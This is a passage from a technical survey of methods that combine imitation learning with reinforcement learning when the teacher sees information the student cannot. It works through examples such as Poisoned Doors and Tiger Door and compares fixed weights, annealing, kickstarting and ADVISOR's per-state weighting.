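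For example, suppose two states are equally likely and a signal identifies the current one correctly 75% of the time, which makes κ equal to 0.5. Action A earns 1 in the first state and nothing in the second. Action B earns 0.01 in the second state and nothing in the first. The teacher knows the state and always chooses the action that earns something. A student who sees only the signal does best by ignoring it and always choosing A, which earns 0.5 on average. The ideal imitator chooses A 75% of the time when the signal indicates the first state and 25% when it indicates the second, and earns only about 0.32. The demonstrations show which action is better in each state, but not that the better action earns a hundred times more in the first state than in the second.

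The deterministic filter condition rules out such cases by requiring the student's history to reveal the state exactly. It covers tasks in which only the observations are random, tasks in which no two states can produce the same observation, and tasks in which a run of recent observations and actions always identifies the state, even if the required length is unknown. Tiger-Treasure fails the condition at the first step.

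Under this condition, the paper splits the student's training into two parts. One part uses the full state to train a teacher, and the other trains a decoder that tracks the current state from the student's history. The student runs the decoder at each step and does what the teacher would do in the decoded state. If the decoder makes an error in at most 1% of the teacher's episodes, the student behaves exactly as the teacher does in the rest, so its expected return is below the teacher's by at most 1% of the highest possible return.

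When observations are informative but do not reveal the state exactly, the paper trains the student on the reward instead. Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, an ordinary asymmetric actor-critic can need more than a polynomial number of episodes. A version that also learns the student's beliefs about the state needs only a polynomial number, although its computing time grows somewhat faster than polynomially.

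#### Records that leave out what the teacher saw

Sometimes the student will see everything the teacher saw, but the records of the teacher's behaviour are incomplete. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation. For example, a robot might be learning to help injured patients put on a coat. The records show that carers start with the left sleeve 70% of the time, but not which arm was injured. The carers may start with the injured arm, if 70% of the patients had injured left arms, or with the healthy arm, if 70% had injured right arms. Both explanations fit the records, but if one rule is the best possible, the other is the worst.

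Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that this can happen when the missing fact affects the reward but not what happens next, and when nobody knows how often each case occurred in the records. If the missing fact affects what happens next but not the reward, imitation can succeed as long as the records cover every kind of case the student will meet. Any policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions then earns the same reward as the teacher. In Tiger-Treasure, the tiger's location affects only which room each door leads to, so a student able to see the tiger could learn from the teacher's records.

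When the true reward is available, the student can be trained to maximise it, minus a penalty for differences between the student's behaviour and the records. The simplest version of this method is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy when the mix of cases in the records differs from the mix the student meets. If the recorded episodes are resampled during training to match the student's current behaviour as closely as possible, the student provably converges to an optimal policy.

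## A fixed weight on the two losses

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of training is to choose a number w between 0 and 1 and minimise

L(π) = w·L_IL(π) + (1−w)·L_RL(π).

Here L_IL is the imitation loss, such as the cross-entropy, and L_RL is a loss that falls as the expected return rises, in the simplest case −J(π). Dividing by 1−w does not change which policy is best, so the student is in effect maximising

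J(π) − α·L_IL(π), with α = w/(1−w).

The coefficient α is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of imitation loss. It is 1 when w is 0.5 and 9 when w is 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues included this mixture among the methods they compared with their own. In two navigation tasks, Weihs and colleagues simply added the two losses, which makes α equal to 1.

### What the mixture optimises

Poisoned Doors is small enough to solve exactly if entering the right code at door 1 counts as a single action worth 1. Opening one of the other three doors earns −2/3 on average. Let q be the total probability that the student opens one of those three. It cannot tell them apart, and the cross-entropy is lowest when it divides q equally, so each door gets q/3. The expected return is

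J = (1−q) × 1 + q × (−2/3) = 1 − 5q/3.

The teacher always opens one of the three doors, and the student gives that door a probability of q/3, so the cross-entropy is −log(q/3). The student therefore maximises

1 − 5q/3 + α log(q/3).

The derivative is −5/3 + α/q, which is zero when q = 3α/5. Substituting this into the return gives J = 1 − α. The solution holds until α reaches 5/3, where q is 1 and the student is the ideal imitator.

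| Weight w | α | Chance of opening a door without a code | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 20% | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.625 or more | 5/3 or more | 100% | −2/3 |

With equal weights, the student learns the code but still earns no more than an agent that goes to door 1 and enters a wrong code. Any weight above zero on the imitation loss reduces the student's reward. The cross-entropy grows without limit as the student's probability for the teacher's action approaches zero, so the student always keeps some chance of opening the doors that the teacher opens.

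The same weight can reduce the return slightly or severely, depending on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the task were ten times larger, the best return would be 10 and the mixture's return would be 10 − α, so equal weights would remove a tenth of the return instead of all of it. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice as searching for the best α separately on every task.

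The calculation also assumes that the student already knows the code. At the start of training it doesn't, so door 1 is worth almost nothing to it. Repeating the calculation with a value of 0 for door 1 gives q = 3α/2, which reaches 1 when α is 2/3 and w is 0.4. For weights between 0.4 and 0.625, then, a student that already knew the code would use it some of the time, but one that starts without it will learn to avoid door 1 and never learn the code.

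### The direction of the cross-entropy

The loss used so far, −Σₐ μ(a|s) log π(a|h), weights each term by the teacher's probability. Some methods swap the two policies and use

−Σₐ π(a|h) log μ(a|s),

which weights each term by the student's probability. The teacher-weighted loss charges the student for failing to do what the teacher does. The student-weighted loss charges it for doing what the teacher would not.

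Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, worked out which policy minimizes each loss when the student sees the same state as the teacher. The teacher-weighted loss is lowest when the student matches all of the teacher's action probabilities. The student-weighted loss averages −log μ(a|s) over the student's own actions, so it is lowest when the student always takes the teacher's most likely action, where that value is smallest. If the teacher goes left 60% of the time, a student trained on the teacher-weighted loss does too, but one trained on the student-weighted loss always goes left.

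The student-weighted loss is infinite if the student ever does something to which the teacher gives zero probability, so Shenfeld and colleagues clip the loss. In Poisoned Doors, with the loss capped at C, opening door 1 always gives a loss of C because the teacher never does it. Opening any other door gives a loss of zero in the third of episodes when the teacher would have chosen it and C in the rest, for an average of 2C/3. Subtracting α times the average loss from the expected reward gives door 1 a value of 1 − αC and each of the others a value of −2/3 − 2αC/3.

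The total is now linear in q, so the best q is at one end of its range. If αC is below 5, the student always uses door 1 and earns 1. If αC is above 5, it never uses door 1 and earns −2/3. With a cap of 10, the switch happens at α = 0.5, or w = 1/3, so raising w from 0.33 to 0.34 lowers the student's reward from 1 to −2/3.

Above the threshold, always opening door 2 gives the student exactly the same loss as choosing at random among the three doors. The loss therefore does not favor spreading its choices, and the policy-averaging theorem does not apply. Shenfeld and colleagues state the theorem for the student-weighted loss and cite Weihs and colleagues for the proof, but that proof requires weighting by the teacher's probabilities.

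The two losses can also lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a student can go left, go right or wait, but cannot observe which of two equally likely states it is in. In one state the teacher goes left 89% of the time, right 1% and waits 10%. In the other state, left and right are exchanged. Under the teacher-weighted loss the student waits 10% of the time, as the averaging theorem predicts. Under the student-weighted loss it always waits, because −log μ averages 2.30 for waiting and 2.36 for going either way. This apparent hedging is a fluke, because it depends on small probabilities that the teacher may have for no good reason. If the teacher waited 9% of the time and went the favoured way 90%, the student would never wait.

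Many methods use the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy. When teacher and student see the same state and the student can represent any policy, both directions of the KL divergence are lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly. When the teacher uses information hidden from the student, the teacher-weighted version leads the student to the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities, while the student-weighted version leads it to their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. In the example above, the geometric mean makes the student wait about 35% of the time.

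For continuous actions, Czarnecki and colleagues consider a teacher whose distribution has several peaks and a student that can represent fewer. The teacher-weighted divergence puts the student between the peaks, while the student-weighted divergence puts it on one of them. The student-weighted divergence therefore solves the problem of the tree that the teacher passes on the left or the right, provided the teacher chooses a side at random. It doesn't help if a fact hidden from the student determines the side, because the teacher then has a single peak in each state. With a bell-shaped peak, −log μ is the squared distance from the teacher's action plus a constant, and the average of the two squared distances is lowest halfway between the two actions. The student then steers at the tree under either divergence, unless a cap on the loss gives the middle the same loss as a wrong side.

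### A loss at each state or a penalty on the reward

The mixture can also hold the student responsible for future disagreement with the teacher. Instead of adding a loss at each state, the developer subtracts an *imitation penalty* from each step's reward. The student then maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − α·D(μ(·|sₜ), π(·|hₜ)) ) ],

where D measures the disagreement at that step. Shenfeld and colleagues train on this objective with the capped student-weighted cross-entropy. Nguyen and colleagues leave the choice of D open and took the idea from soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that pays the agent a bonus for acting randomly. That bonus leads the agent towards situations where it can afford to be random. By the same logic, the imitation penalty leads the student towards situations where it can agree with the teacher, which usually means situations where it knows what is going on.

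The task of crossing a grid in the dark shows the difference. Suppose the crossing takes 20 steps, the student disagrees with the teacher at half of them while the lights are off, and each disagreement adds C to the student's loss. Its expected loss is then 10C if the lights stay off. Turning them on adds C once, because the teacher never touches the switch, but the student can then follow the teacher without further loss. A student that takes future losses into account will therefore turn on the lights even if the task gives no reward. If the loss is instead minimized separately at each state, imitation alone teaches the student never to touch the switch.

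The reward still matters because, under the imitation penalty alone, walking into a pool of lava is as good as going to the light switch. The lava also carries a penalty of about C, and it ends the episode, so the agent incurs no further penalty for disagreement.

When the student collects the training data, the states it visits change as it learns, but the update from the loss at each state ignores this. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that such updates are in general not the gradient of any function, so they do not reduce any single quantity. In simple tasks with no reward, the student still converges to the teacher. Once a reward is added, it may never converge, though their example of this depends on a teacher that can distinguish states that the student cannot.

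In the example, the student enters a left or right room and then moves left or right inside it, but it cannot tell which room it is in. The rewards are as follows.

| | Then left | Then right |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −2 |
| Right room | 0 | −3 |

The teacher can tell the rooms apart. It has no preference in the left room but favours moving right in the right room, where the imitation loss is −4 times the student's probability of moving right. Let p be the probability of entering the right room and q the probability of then moving left. The combined updates raise p when q is above one half and raise q when p is below one half.

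A student that usually moves left therefore starts to choose the right room more often, because moving left there has no penalty. But the more time it spends there, the more the imitation loss trains it to move right, which has a penalty of 3. The student then goes back to the left room, where the imitation loss does not apply and the reward trains it to move left again, so the probabilities circle forever around one half.

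The remedy is to subtract the imitation loss at the next step from the reward. The student's updates then account for how its present action affects later disagreement with the teacher. They follow a true gradient, and the cycle disappears. But the resulting policy can be bad. In this example, the student ends up entering the right room and moving right, for a return of −3, the worst in the game. The imitation loss is negative there, so subtracting it adds a bonus of up to 4 for being in the right room and following the teacher.

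Adding 4 to the loss would make it a penalty for disobeying, and the student would avoid the right room and earn −1, when the best possible return is 0. A constant makes no difference when the loss is minimized at each state separately, but it matters to a student that plans ahead, because the student can choose whether to visit the states where the constant applies. The choice between cross-entropy and KL divergence matters for the same reason. Teacher-weighted cross-entropy includes the teacher's entropy, so using it as a penalty discourages the student from visiting states where the teacher acts randomly, even if the student copies the teacher perfectly there.

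Penalties can also make training noisier. Czarnecki and colleagues added useless actions to randomly generated grid worlds, raising the number of actions from 4 to about 4,000. Learning became drastically slower when the student-weighted cross-entropy entered only through the reward for the sampled actions. They restored the speed by computing the expected disagreement at the current step directly, over all actions, and including only the disagreement at later steps in the reward.

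### Warm starts and annealing

A *warm start* sets w to 1 for the first part of training and to 0 for the rest. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose developers first trained a network to predict expert moves and then used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. *Annealing* lowers w to zero gradually. With either method, the student ends by training on the true reward alone, so the final objective has no bias towards the teacher. In the closed-form solution, the return 1 − α rises to 1 as α falls to zero.

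The student still has to get there from where imitation left it. In Poisoned Doors, suppose imitation has reduced the chance of choosing door 1 to one in a thousand. For a network that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way (a softmax), the average push that the policy gradient gives to an action's score is

π(a)·(Q(a) − V),

where V is the student's average return. While the code is unknown, door 1 earns 0 and V is about −2/3, so the push is about 0.00067. An untrained student that chooses among the four doors at random has a V of −1/2 and gets a push of 0.125, nearly 200 times as strong.

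Reinforcement learning eventually brings the student back to door 1, because a reward of 0 is better than −2/3. The student then has to find the code. If each of the M symbols has three possible values, a random attempt succeeds with probability 3⁻ᴹ. A ten-symbol code takes 59,049 attempts on average, and a twenty-symbol code takes about 3.5 billion. The warm start delays this search and does not shorten it, since the demonstrations don't contain any of the code. Weihs and colleagues call the warm start "strictly worse" here than starting without imitation.

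Annealing has the same problem. While w is above 0.4, the student learns to avoid door 1, and it does little to search for the code until w falls below that. A slow schedule therefore wastes more of the training than a fast one. But if the teacher demonstrates most of what the student needs, these methods can greatly reduce the exploration needed, as in the tasks they were designed for.

### Early methods and their shared assumption

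*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) introduced DQfD, which adds imitation to Q-learning, a method that learns the value Q(s,a) of each action and then takes the action with the highest value. Its imitation loss is

maxₐ [ Q(s,a) + m(a) ] − Q(s,a_E),

where a_E is the demonstrated action and m(a) is a margin that is zero for a_E and positive for every other action. If the margin is 0.5, the demonstrated action has a value of 2 and the best alternative has 1.8, the loss is 0.3. It falls to zero when the demonstrated action leads by at least 0.5. DQfD first trains on the demonstrations alone, using this loss together with two Q-learning losses and a term that keeps the network's weights small. Afterwards it mixes in the agent's own experience, to which the imitation loss does not apply. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, DQfD generally started better, learned faster and earned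 more on Atari games than the same kind of agent without demonstrations.

In Poisoned Doors, the imitation loss would work against the reward. For every demonstration, the loss requires one of the open doors to have a higher value than door 1, so it would push down the value of door 1 even after the student has learned the code.

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, combined a warm start with annealing. Their method, the demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), begins with behavioural cloning and then follows the gradient

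Σ A(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) + αₖ Σ ∇ log π(a|s),

where the first sum is over the student's own actions and the second is over the demonstrations. The second sum is the behavioural-cloning gradient, so αₖ plays the same part as α in the mixture. As *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) explains, this weight decays exponentially to zero during training.

The researchers tested DAPG on a simulated robot hand with 24 joints in four tasks: moving a ball, turning a pen, opening a door and hammering in a nail. Each task had 25 demonstrations. A person recorded most of them in virtual reality, but turning a pen without a sense of touch was so hard that a program trained by reinforcement learning supplied those demonstrations instead. The researchers added a little random motion to the hand during recording so that the data would cover more than the perfect path. The demonstrations cut the experience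 needed to the equivalent of a few hours on a real robot, and the resulting movements were smoother and worked better when the task varied. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used the method on physical hands.

*Kickstarting* uses a trained agent as the teacher instead of recorded demonstrations. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) let the student act, ran the teacher on the same situations, and added the teacher-weighted cross-entropy to the reinforcement learning loss. They tested this on 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, with scores scaled so that 100 is human level. The teacher was a small network, and the student was much larger.

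| Training of the large student | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| α fixed at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| α fixed at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| α from 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| α from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| α from 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| α from 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 40.7 | 60.5 |
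| α from 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |

The teacher's final score was 39.7. All the kickstarted students reached about that level within a billion frames, but those with a fixed weight hardly improved after that. By the end they were more than ten points behind a student with no teacher. Lowering the weight to zero fixed this if it was done quickly enough. Annealing from 2 over 2 billion frames gave no benefit in the end, while annealing from 2 over 1 billion gave one of the best scores. Schmitt and colleagues note that the need for a quick reduction was not obvious in advance.

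The teacher received the same observations as the student, so an imitation gap from missing information could not have caused the plateau. The fixed weight held the student back because the teacher was weaker than the student could become.

One of the tasks also shows that imitation can teach a student to use its memory. The agent had to find the same goal in a maze several times, starting from a different place each time, and an agent that forgot the layout could not score above 300. The student trained without a teacher never learned to remember the layout, but a student kickstarted by single-task teachers did. Although the loss only compared actions, the student had to remember the maze to predict what the teacher would do.

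*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) later used kickstarting to train an agent called AdA. It applied the extra loss only for the first four billion training steps, with a teacher less than a tenth of AdA's size.

DQfD, DAPG and kickstarting all assume that the teacher's action is a sensible target given what the student can see. Weihs and colleagues point out that earlier work on combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning assumed, openly or not, that expert and student observe the same state. Rajeswaran and colleagues, for example, formulate their problem as an MDP, and *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes most algorithms like DQfD as working in the fully observable case. Kickstarting relaxes the assumption of full observability a little, since both agents in the maze had the same partial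 view of the state.

### When a fixed weight does no harm

If teacher and student have the same information and the teacher is optimal, the same policy minimizes both losses. The weight then affects how fast the student learns but not what it should learn. A better-informed teacher is also harmless when the optimality gap is zero. With door 1 bricked up, for example, every w leads to the same return.

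New work still mixes the two losses with a constant weight. *GoldenStart* (2026) trains a policy on the sum of a weighted squared distance from a teacher's actions, the value of the policy's own actions and a bonus for randomness. The teacher and the student receive both the same state and the same random noise, so the student has no hidden information to average over.

When the teacher and student have the same information, the remaining danger is a flawed teacher. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this with a teacher whose preferred action they had altered at random in 25% of states. Students that only copied the teacher ended with about 2 to 4 points, and adding the true reward raised this to about 6.5. Students that copied the teacher only in states where its expected return was higher than their own reached about 7.

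The relative weight of the imitation loss can also decay without a schedule. *Bridging Imitation and Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) derives a combined loss for a learner that starts with L recorded episodes from an imperfect expert. The imitation term sums over only those L episodes, while the reinforcement learning term also includes every episode the learner has completed. With 10 recordings, the reinforcement learning term covers 20 episodes after the learner's first 10 attempts and 1,010 after its first 1,000, so the expert's influence is strong at first and fades as the learner gathers its own data.

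The loss includes an estimate of the expert's competence, β. Hao and colleagues use the same exp(Q/τ) model of an error-prone teacher as in the previous section, but write β for 1/τ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. They proved that if the expert is competent enough, the regret bound for a more exact but impractical version of their algorithm shrinks exponentially with the number of recordings.

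They tested the practical version on Deep Sea, a small grid where each step towards a distant reward carries a slight penalty, so a learner with no guidance tends to stop moving towards it. Modelling the expert's choices helped greatly when β was high. When β was low, modelling them worked little better than treating the recordings as ordinary experience. The estimate of β only had to be of the right order of magnitude, but when it was far too low, the learner ignored most of the information in the expert's choices.

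## Weighting state by state

With a fixed weight, the teacher has the same influence on every decision, even though its advice may help with only some of them. In Poisoned Doors, the student should ignore the teacher when choosing a door, but after choosing door 1 it needs a code that the teacher may be able to supply. Weihs and colleagues designed ADVISOR (Adaptive Insubordination) for such cases. It gives each state its own weight, so that the student imitates the teacher where it can predict the teacher's action and learns from the reward elsewhere.

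### How ADVISOR sets the weight

The student has two actors, each with its own action probabilities. The *main actor* chooses what the student does. The *auxiliary actor* never chooses actions and learns only by imitation, so it comes to approximate the ideal imitator πᴵᴸ. In the grid tasks, both actors share a recurrent network and differ only in their final layer. Training repeats five steps.

1. The main actor acts for a while, and the algorithm records the observations and rewards.
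2. At each state along the way, the teacher supplies its action and the auxiliary actor supplies its probabilities.
3. The algorithm computes the divergence between the two, d(s) = KL( μ(·|s) ‖ π_aux(·|h) ).
4. It turns the divergence into a weight, w(s) = exp(−β·d(s)), where a larger β makes the weight fall faster.
5. The main actor takes a gradient step on E[ w(s)·L_IL(s) + (1−w(s))·L_RL(s) ], and the auxiliary actor takes one on the imitation loss alone.

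If the teacher always chooses a single action, d(s) is −log p, where p is the probability that the auxiliary actor gives that action. The weight is then p^β.

| Auxiliary actor's probability for the teacher's action | w at β = 4 | w at β = 8 | w at β = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 0.06 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |
| 1/3 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | below 0.001 |

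The last row shows the first decision in Poisoned Doors with four doors. A trained auxiliary actor gives each of the three open doors a probability of one third, so the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.10, and the weight is 3^(−β). At β = 4 this is about 0.012, which corresponds to α = 1/80. By the formulas for a fixed weight, a student that knew the code would earn about 0.99, but one that didn't would still go to door 1 about 98% of the time.

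The weight depends on the full state, so it can differ between situations that look the same to the student. In the corridor, the goal is on the right in 80% of episodes. At β = 4, the first step has a weight of 0.8⁴, or 0.41, when the goal is on the right, and 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, when it is on the left. Advice to go right therefore outweighs advice to go left by about 1,000 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 under plain imitation. This does no harm in the corridor, since going right first is the best plan, but the algorithm has no way to check this. In their appendix, Weihs and colleagues suggest averaging the divergence over all the states that look alike to the student, which would give both cases a weight of about 0.14. They did not compare the two versions in experiments.

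They also point out that the auxiliary actor is still learning while the algorithm relies on it. Early in training it predicts the teacher badly everywhere, so the weight is low even in states where imitation would soon work perfectly. They suggest using saved copies of the auxiliary actor to forecast how good it will eventually be, though this makes the program much more complicated.

### How the student learns the code

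Reinforcement learning alone scores 0 in Poisoned Doors because it doesn't find the code. Each attempt takes eleven steps, one to choose the door and ten to enter the symbols. The 300,000 training steps allow at most about 27,000 attempts, fewer than half the number of possible codes. Turning off imitation for the choice of door would not help with this search, so ADVISOR must get the code another way.

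The most likely source is the teacher. Weihs and colleagues do not say what it advises after the student has chosen door 1, but they assume that it can name an action in any state. The other doors are no longer available by then, so the best action is to enter the next symbol of the code. The teacher can tell a student at door 1 to do this, even though it would never go there itself.

At first the student would try all the doors, but it would soon learn from the reward to avoid the three open ones. Each visit to door 1 would give the auxiliary actor up to ten labelled symbols. Because the code is the same in every episode, the auxiliary actor would learn to predict the symbols, and the weight on imitation would rise towards 1 at those steps. The main actor would then copy the code and start to receive the reward of 1.

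Another result supports this explanation. A variant of ADVISOR applies the same weights to recorded demonstrations, so it receives the teacher's advice only in states that the teacher visited. The recordings never include door 1, and this variant scored 0, the same as reinforcement learning alone.

The order of events matters too. Ordinary cloning on the student's own attempts can also receive labels at door 1, but it trains the student to stop going there. Warming up the student with imitation before switching to ADVISOR has the same effect, and two such versions scored −0.13 and −0.10.

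### Results

Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks. For nine of the tasks (Poisoned Doors and eight grid mazes), they used the 50 random draws of settings and the best-of-ten scoring described earlier. This meant training 750 models per task, according to their code page. They drew β from 4, 8, 16 and 32. The reward in a maze is 0 for failure and up to 1 for success, with shorter routes earning more.

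| Method | Poisoned Doors | Lava maze | Lava maze with light switch | Walled maze with light switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Cloning, student acts | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Cloning, teacher acts | −0.62 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Fixed mixture | −0.59 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning (student acts), then reinforcement learning | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
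| ADVISOR with recorded demonstrations | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.06 |

In Poisoned Doors, the warm start scored −0.17, the best of the standard combinations of the two losses. The fixed mixture scored −0.59, no better than DAgger. This fits the previous section's calculation, in which a student trained with equal weights learns to avoid door 1 before it knows the code.

The light-switch results have a similar explanation. In the dark, the student cannot predict the teacher's turns, so the imitation weight is low and the student learns mostly from the reward. If it happens to use the switch, it can see the maze and easily predict the teacher. Imitation then guides it to the goal, and the reward there makes it more likely to use the switch next time. Reinforcement learning alone would have to find both the switch and a safe route through the lava by chance. ADVISOR also did well with a faulty switch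 that lights the maze for only one step at a time. With lava, it scored 0.77 on this version, while no method outside the ADVISOR family exceeded 0.04.

On the ordinary lava maze, plain ADVISOR scored 0.18, while cloning from the teacher's own runs scored 0.88. The student can predict the teacher well enough here, but when it acts for itself it keeps stepping into lava, which ends the episode before it reaches the later parts of the maze. The variant with recorded demonstrations avoids this and scored 0.96, but it fails completely on the light-switch version with lava because the teacher never uses the switch. In the paper's summary, "ADVISOR-based" methods match or beat every other category on all nine tasks, but those results take the best of four variants for each task, so a developer would have to know which variant to use.

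In 2D-Lighthouse, ADVISOR kept episodes short for every combination of viewing radii. When teacher and student saw equally far, it came within 5% of the optimum in all 25 runs at every radius, while cloning often fell short. The researchers suspect that the reward encouraged the student to explore early on, which led it to places where imitation was easier.

The remaining three tasks are closer to practical robotics. In PointNav, a simulated robot with a camera must reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. In ObjectNav, it must find an object of a given kind, such as a baseball bat. In both tasks, the teacher follows the shortest path on a map that the student does not have. In CoopNav, three agents with limited sight must spread out to cover three landmarks, and their teachers can see everything.

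| Method | PointNav success | ObjectNav success | CoopNav reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.0% | 31.6% | −456.0 |
| Imitation | 76.7% | 13.6% | −416.7 |
| Fixed mixture | 78.2% | 19.8% | −424.6 |
| ADVISOR | 88.2% | 29.9% | −405.6 |

ADVISOR was clearly ahead in PointNav. In ObjectNav, reinforcement learning found the object slightly more often by the end of training, but ADVISOR scored slightly higher, 14.1 against 13.1, on a measure that also rewards short routes. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR found the object in 22.7% of episodes, while no other method exceeded 12%. A teacher seems to speed up training in ObjectNav a lot without changing the final result much.

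These larger tests are also less thorough. Training one PointNav or ObjectNav model can take a week on a graphics processor, so the researchers did not repeat the search over settings. They chose β by judgement, using 10 for PointNav, 20 for ObjectNav and 0.01 for CoopNav. With β at 0.01, a divergence of ln 3 lowers the weight only to 0.99, so ADVISOR in CoopNav was close to plain imitation unless the divergences were very large.

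### The Tiger Door maze

Shenfeld and colleagues raised the main objection to ADVISOR. In their Tiger Door maze, a corridor splits into two arms, one leading to a goal and the other to a trap. The goal and trap swap places at random between episodes. The student cannot see which is which unless it first touches a button elsewhere in the maze. The teacher always knows, so it walks straight to the goal. A student that imitates the teacher picks an arm at random and succeeds half the time.

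The teacher's first steps are the same wherever the goal is, so the auxiliary actor predicts them easily and the weight stays near 1. The student therefore learns to walk down the corridor past the turning for the button. At the split, the auxiliary actor gives each arm a probability of one half. The weight drops to 1/16 at β = 4, and from there the student learns mainly from the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that this is too late, because the student should have left the teacher's route earlier.

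Turning back at the split would not solve the problem. As soon as the student steps back into the corridor, the teacher advises it to return to the split, whichever arm holds the goal. That advice is predictable, so the weight goes back up and imitation pulls the student forward again.

It is possible to work out how valuable the button would have to be. Let Δ be the extra return from going to the button, and let p now be the probability that the student does so at the turning. The teacher's action there is to walk on, so the imitation loss is −log(1−p), and the part of the objective that depends on p is

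(1−w)·pΔ + w·log(1−p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − p = α/Δ, with α = w/(1−w) as before, so the student visits the button only if Δ is greater than α. At β = 4, α is about 24 if the auxiliary actor assigns 99% probability to the teacher walking on, and about 250 if it assigns 99.9%. As the auxiliary actor improves, the reward therefore has less influence on whether the student visits the button, the one decision for which the student needs it. If the goal is worth 1 and the trap −1, pressing the button raises the expected return from 0 to 1, ignoring the longer walk. Δ is then 1, and the student never learns to press the button. Even at β = 32 and 99% probability, α is about 2.6, which is still greater than Δ.

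Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with their own version of ADVISOR, which trains the imitator first and then uses it to set the weights. It did well in a lava maze and in Light-Dark Ant, where a four-legged robot must detour through a lit area to find out where it is. In Tiger Door it did no better than pure imitation. It also failed in Memory, where the student has to look into a side room to learn which of two objects to touch. Because they used a reimplementation, these results are weak evidence of how the original program would score on the same tasks. But the argument about the corridor applies to the weighting rule itself, and training the imitator in advance makes the weight in the corridor higher from the start.

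The successes differ from the failures in when the teacher becomes unpredictable. With the light switch, the student is in the dark from the first step and can use the switch wherever it is. The robot in Light-Dark Ant is also unsure of its position from the start. In Tiger Door and Memory, the missing fact doesn't affect the teacher's actions until the student has passed the place where it could have learned that fact. The earlier example of a sign beside a path of 1,000 steps has the same structure, so a student trained with ADVISOR would walk past the sign.

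An imitation penalty that counts future disagreement could lead the student to the button, just as it could to the light switch. Applying ADVISOR's weights to such a penalty would weaken this incentive, because they shrink the penalty at the step where the disagreement occurs.

### Predictable advice and good advice

ADVISOR measures whether the student can predict the teacher, but what matters is whether following the teacher will increase the student's return. In Tiger Door, a student can predict the teacher's advice perfectly and still do badly by following it.

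A teacher that makes consistent mistakes causes the same problem, even without hidden information. Weihs and colleagues tested teachers that gave random advice near the goal, and ADVISOR coped well, scoring 0.80 in the lava maze compared with 0.02 for imitation. Random advice is unpredictable, so the imitation weight falls. But if the teacher always turned left at a junction where it should turn right, the auxiliary actor would learn to predict this, and the weight would approach 1. The student would then copy the mistake with almost no correction from the reward. Czarnecki and colleagues used a teacher whose preferred action was changed in a quarter of the states. Its mistakes are also consistent if those changes stay fixed during training.

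Czarnecki and colleagues' rule, which copies the teacher only where the teacher's expected return is higher than the student's, can catch such mistakes. But it fails in Tiger Door, because the teacher knows where the goal is and so has a higher expected return than the uninformed student everywhere in the corridor. The student would therefore also keep copying under this rule. As in Tiger-Treasure, the useful comparison is between the returns the student would get if it continued on its own after each action.

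The opposite error, ignoring useful advice, is less serious. Copying the earlier teacher, which chooses between two equally short routes, does no harm, but the auxiliary actor gives each route a probability of one half, so ADVISOR largely ignores the advice. If there were ten routes and the other eight led nowhere, the student would lose useful advice about which ones to avoid. It could still learn this from the reward, so the error would mainly slow learning, provided that the reward is not too hard to find.

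### Later weighting rules

The two refinements in Weihs and colleagues' appendix do not resolve the objection. In the corridor, the teacher takes the same action in every state that looks the same to the student, so averaging over those states changes nothing. Forecasting the auxiliary actor's final accuracy would only raise the weight there sooner. Shenfeld and colleagues use a single coefficient for all states in their method, TGRL, and leave a state-dependent one to future work. Some later researchers change the teacher instead. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalises the teacher for actions the student cannot imitate, and Mammadov's *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) hides from the teacher what the student cannot infer.

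*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes a more recent rule that increases imitation when the student cannot predict what will happen next, on the grounds that a student in an unfamiliar state needs more help. ADVISOR, by contrast, reduces imitation when the student cannot predict the teacher. Both rules are reasonable because Haklidir's addresses unfamiliarity, which more experience can remove, while ADVISOR addresses uncertainty about facts the student cannot observe, however much experience it gets.

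The method trains five small networks to predict the student's next observation from its recent history and its action. Let u be the average squared difference between their predictions. The penalty coefficient is

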